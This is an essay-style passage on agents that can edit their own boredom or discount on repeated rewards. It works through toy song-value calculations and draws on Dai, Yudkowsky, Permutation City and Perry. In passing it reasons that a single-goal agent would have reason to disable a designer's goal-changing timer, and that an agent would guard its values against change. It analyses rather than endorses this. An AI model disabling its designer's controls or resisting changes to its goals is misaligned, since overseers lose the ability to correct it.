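An agent that can edit its memories may also be able to edit its boredom. If it removed only some of its boredom, it could end up repeating the one thing that never bores it, as Dai warned.

The thing an agent ends up repeating forever may not be the best one available. Suppose an agent has three songs worth 10, 9 and 8, and it keeps the 0.9 rule for the first two but removes the discount from the third. It plays the best song three times and the second-best twice, after which another play of either is worth 7.29. It then plays the worst song forever, because that song is always worth 8. If it had removed all its discounts, it would play the best song forever.

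Whether an agent would remove the whole discount depends on which utility function it uses to judge the change. Suppose it has 1,000 periods left and has not yet played any of the songs. If it keeps the discount, it will play all three and score about 270. If it removes the discount, it will play the best song 1,000 times. Those plays are worth 100 by its present utility function, so an agent that judges by that function keeps the discount. An agent that wants the highest score by whatever function it has after the change removes the discount, because the same plays would then score 10,000.

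Yudkowsky's argument that an additive agent would not choose to start valuing variety also assumes that the agent judges the change by its present utility function. If agents do judge this way, the designer's first choice is likely to last, whether or not it favours variety. People are less consistent. Dai's music lover misses being moved by a favourite piece and wants to change what he enjoys, even though his present tastes give him little reason to play the piece again.

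Peer, a character in *Permutation City*, never gets bored with making table legs, but a program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. Earlier vocations led him to write over 300 comic operas and to study the brain for 67 years. A designer could similarly build an agent that doesn't discount repeated rewards and give it a timer that changes its goal. Peer accepts that the exoself will probably end his interest in table legs before he has made 200,000. But an agent that wanted only to make as many table legs as possible would have a reason to disable the timer.

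People's reactions to editing out boredom may not be a reliable guide for designers. In the same essay, Alexander describes feeling contempt for beings who have programmed away their boredom and sit in dingy rooms enjoying constant pleasure. When he pictured them as Buddhas on lotus thrones, contemplating the universe in perfect bliss, he was fairly comfortable with that future, even though little had changed except the setting.

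Over a very long life, even a rare impulse to remove the discount could matter. An agent with a fixed 1 percent chance of removing it each year would almost certainly do so within 1,000 years. Perry's calculations about an immortal's wish to die also apply here, and show that removal is not inevitable if the yearly chance keeps falling. If the chance starts at 1 percent and halves every century, the agent has a 77 percent probability of ever removing the discount, or 35 percent if the chance halves every 30 years. When the chance falls this way, most of the risk comes early, so an agent that wanted to keep its discount would need to protect it from the start.
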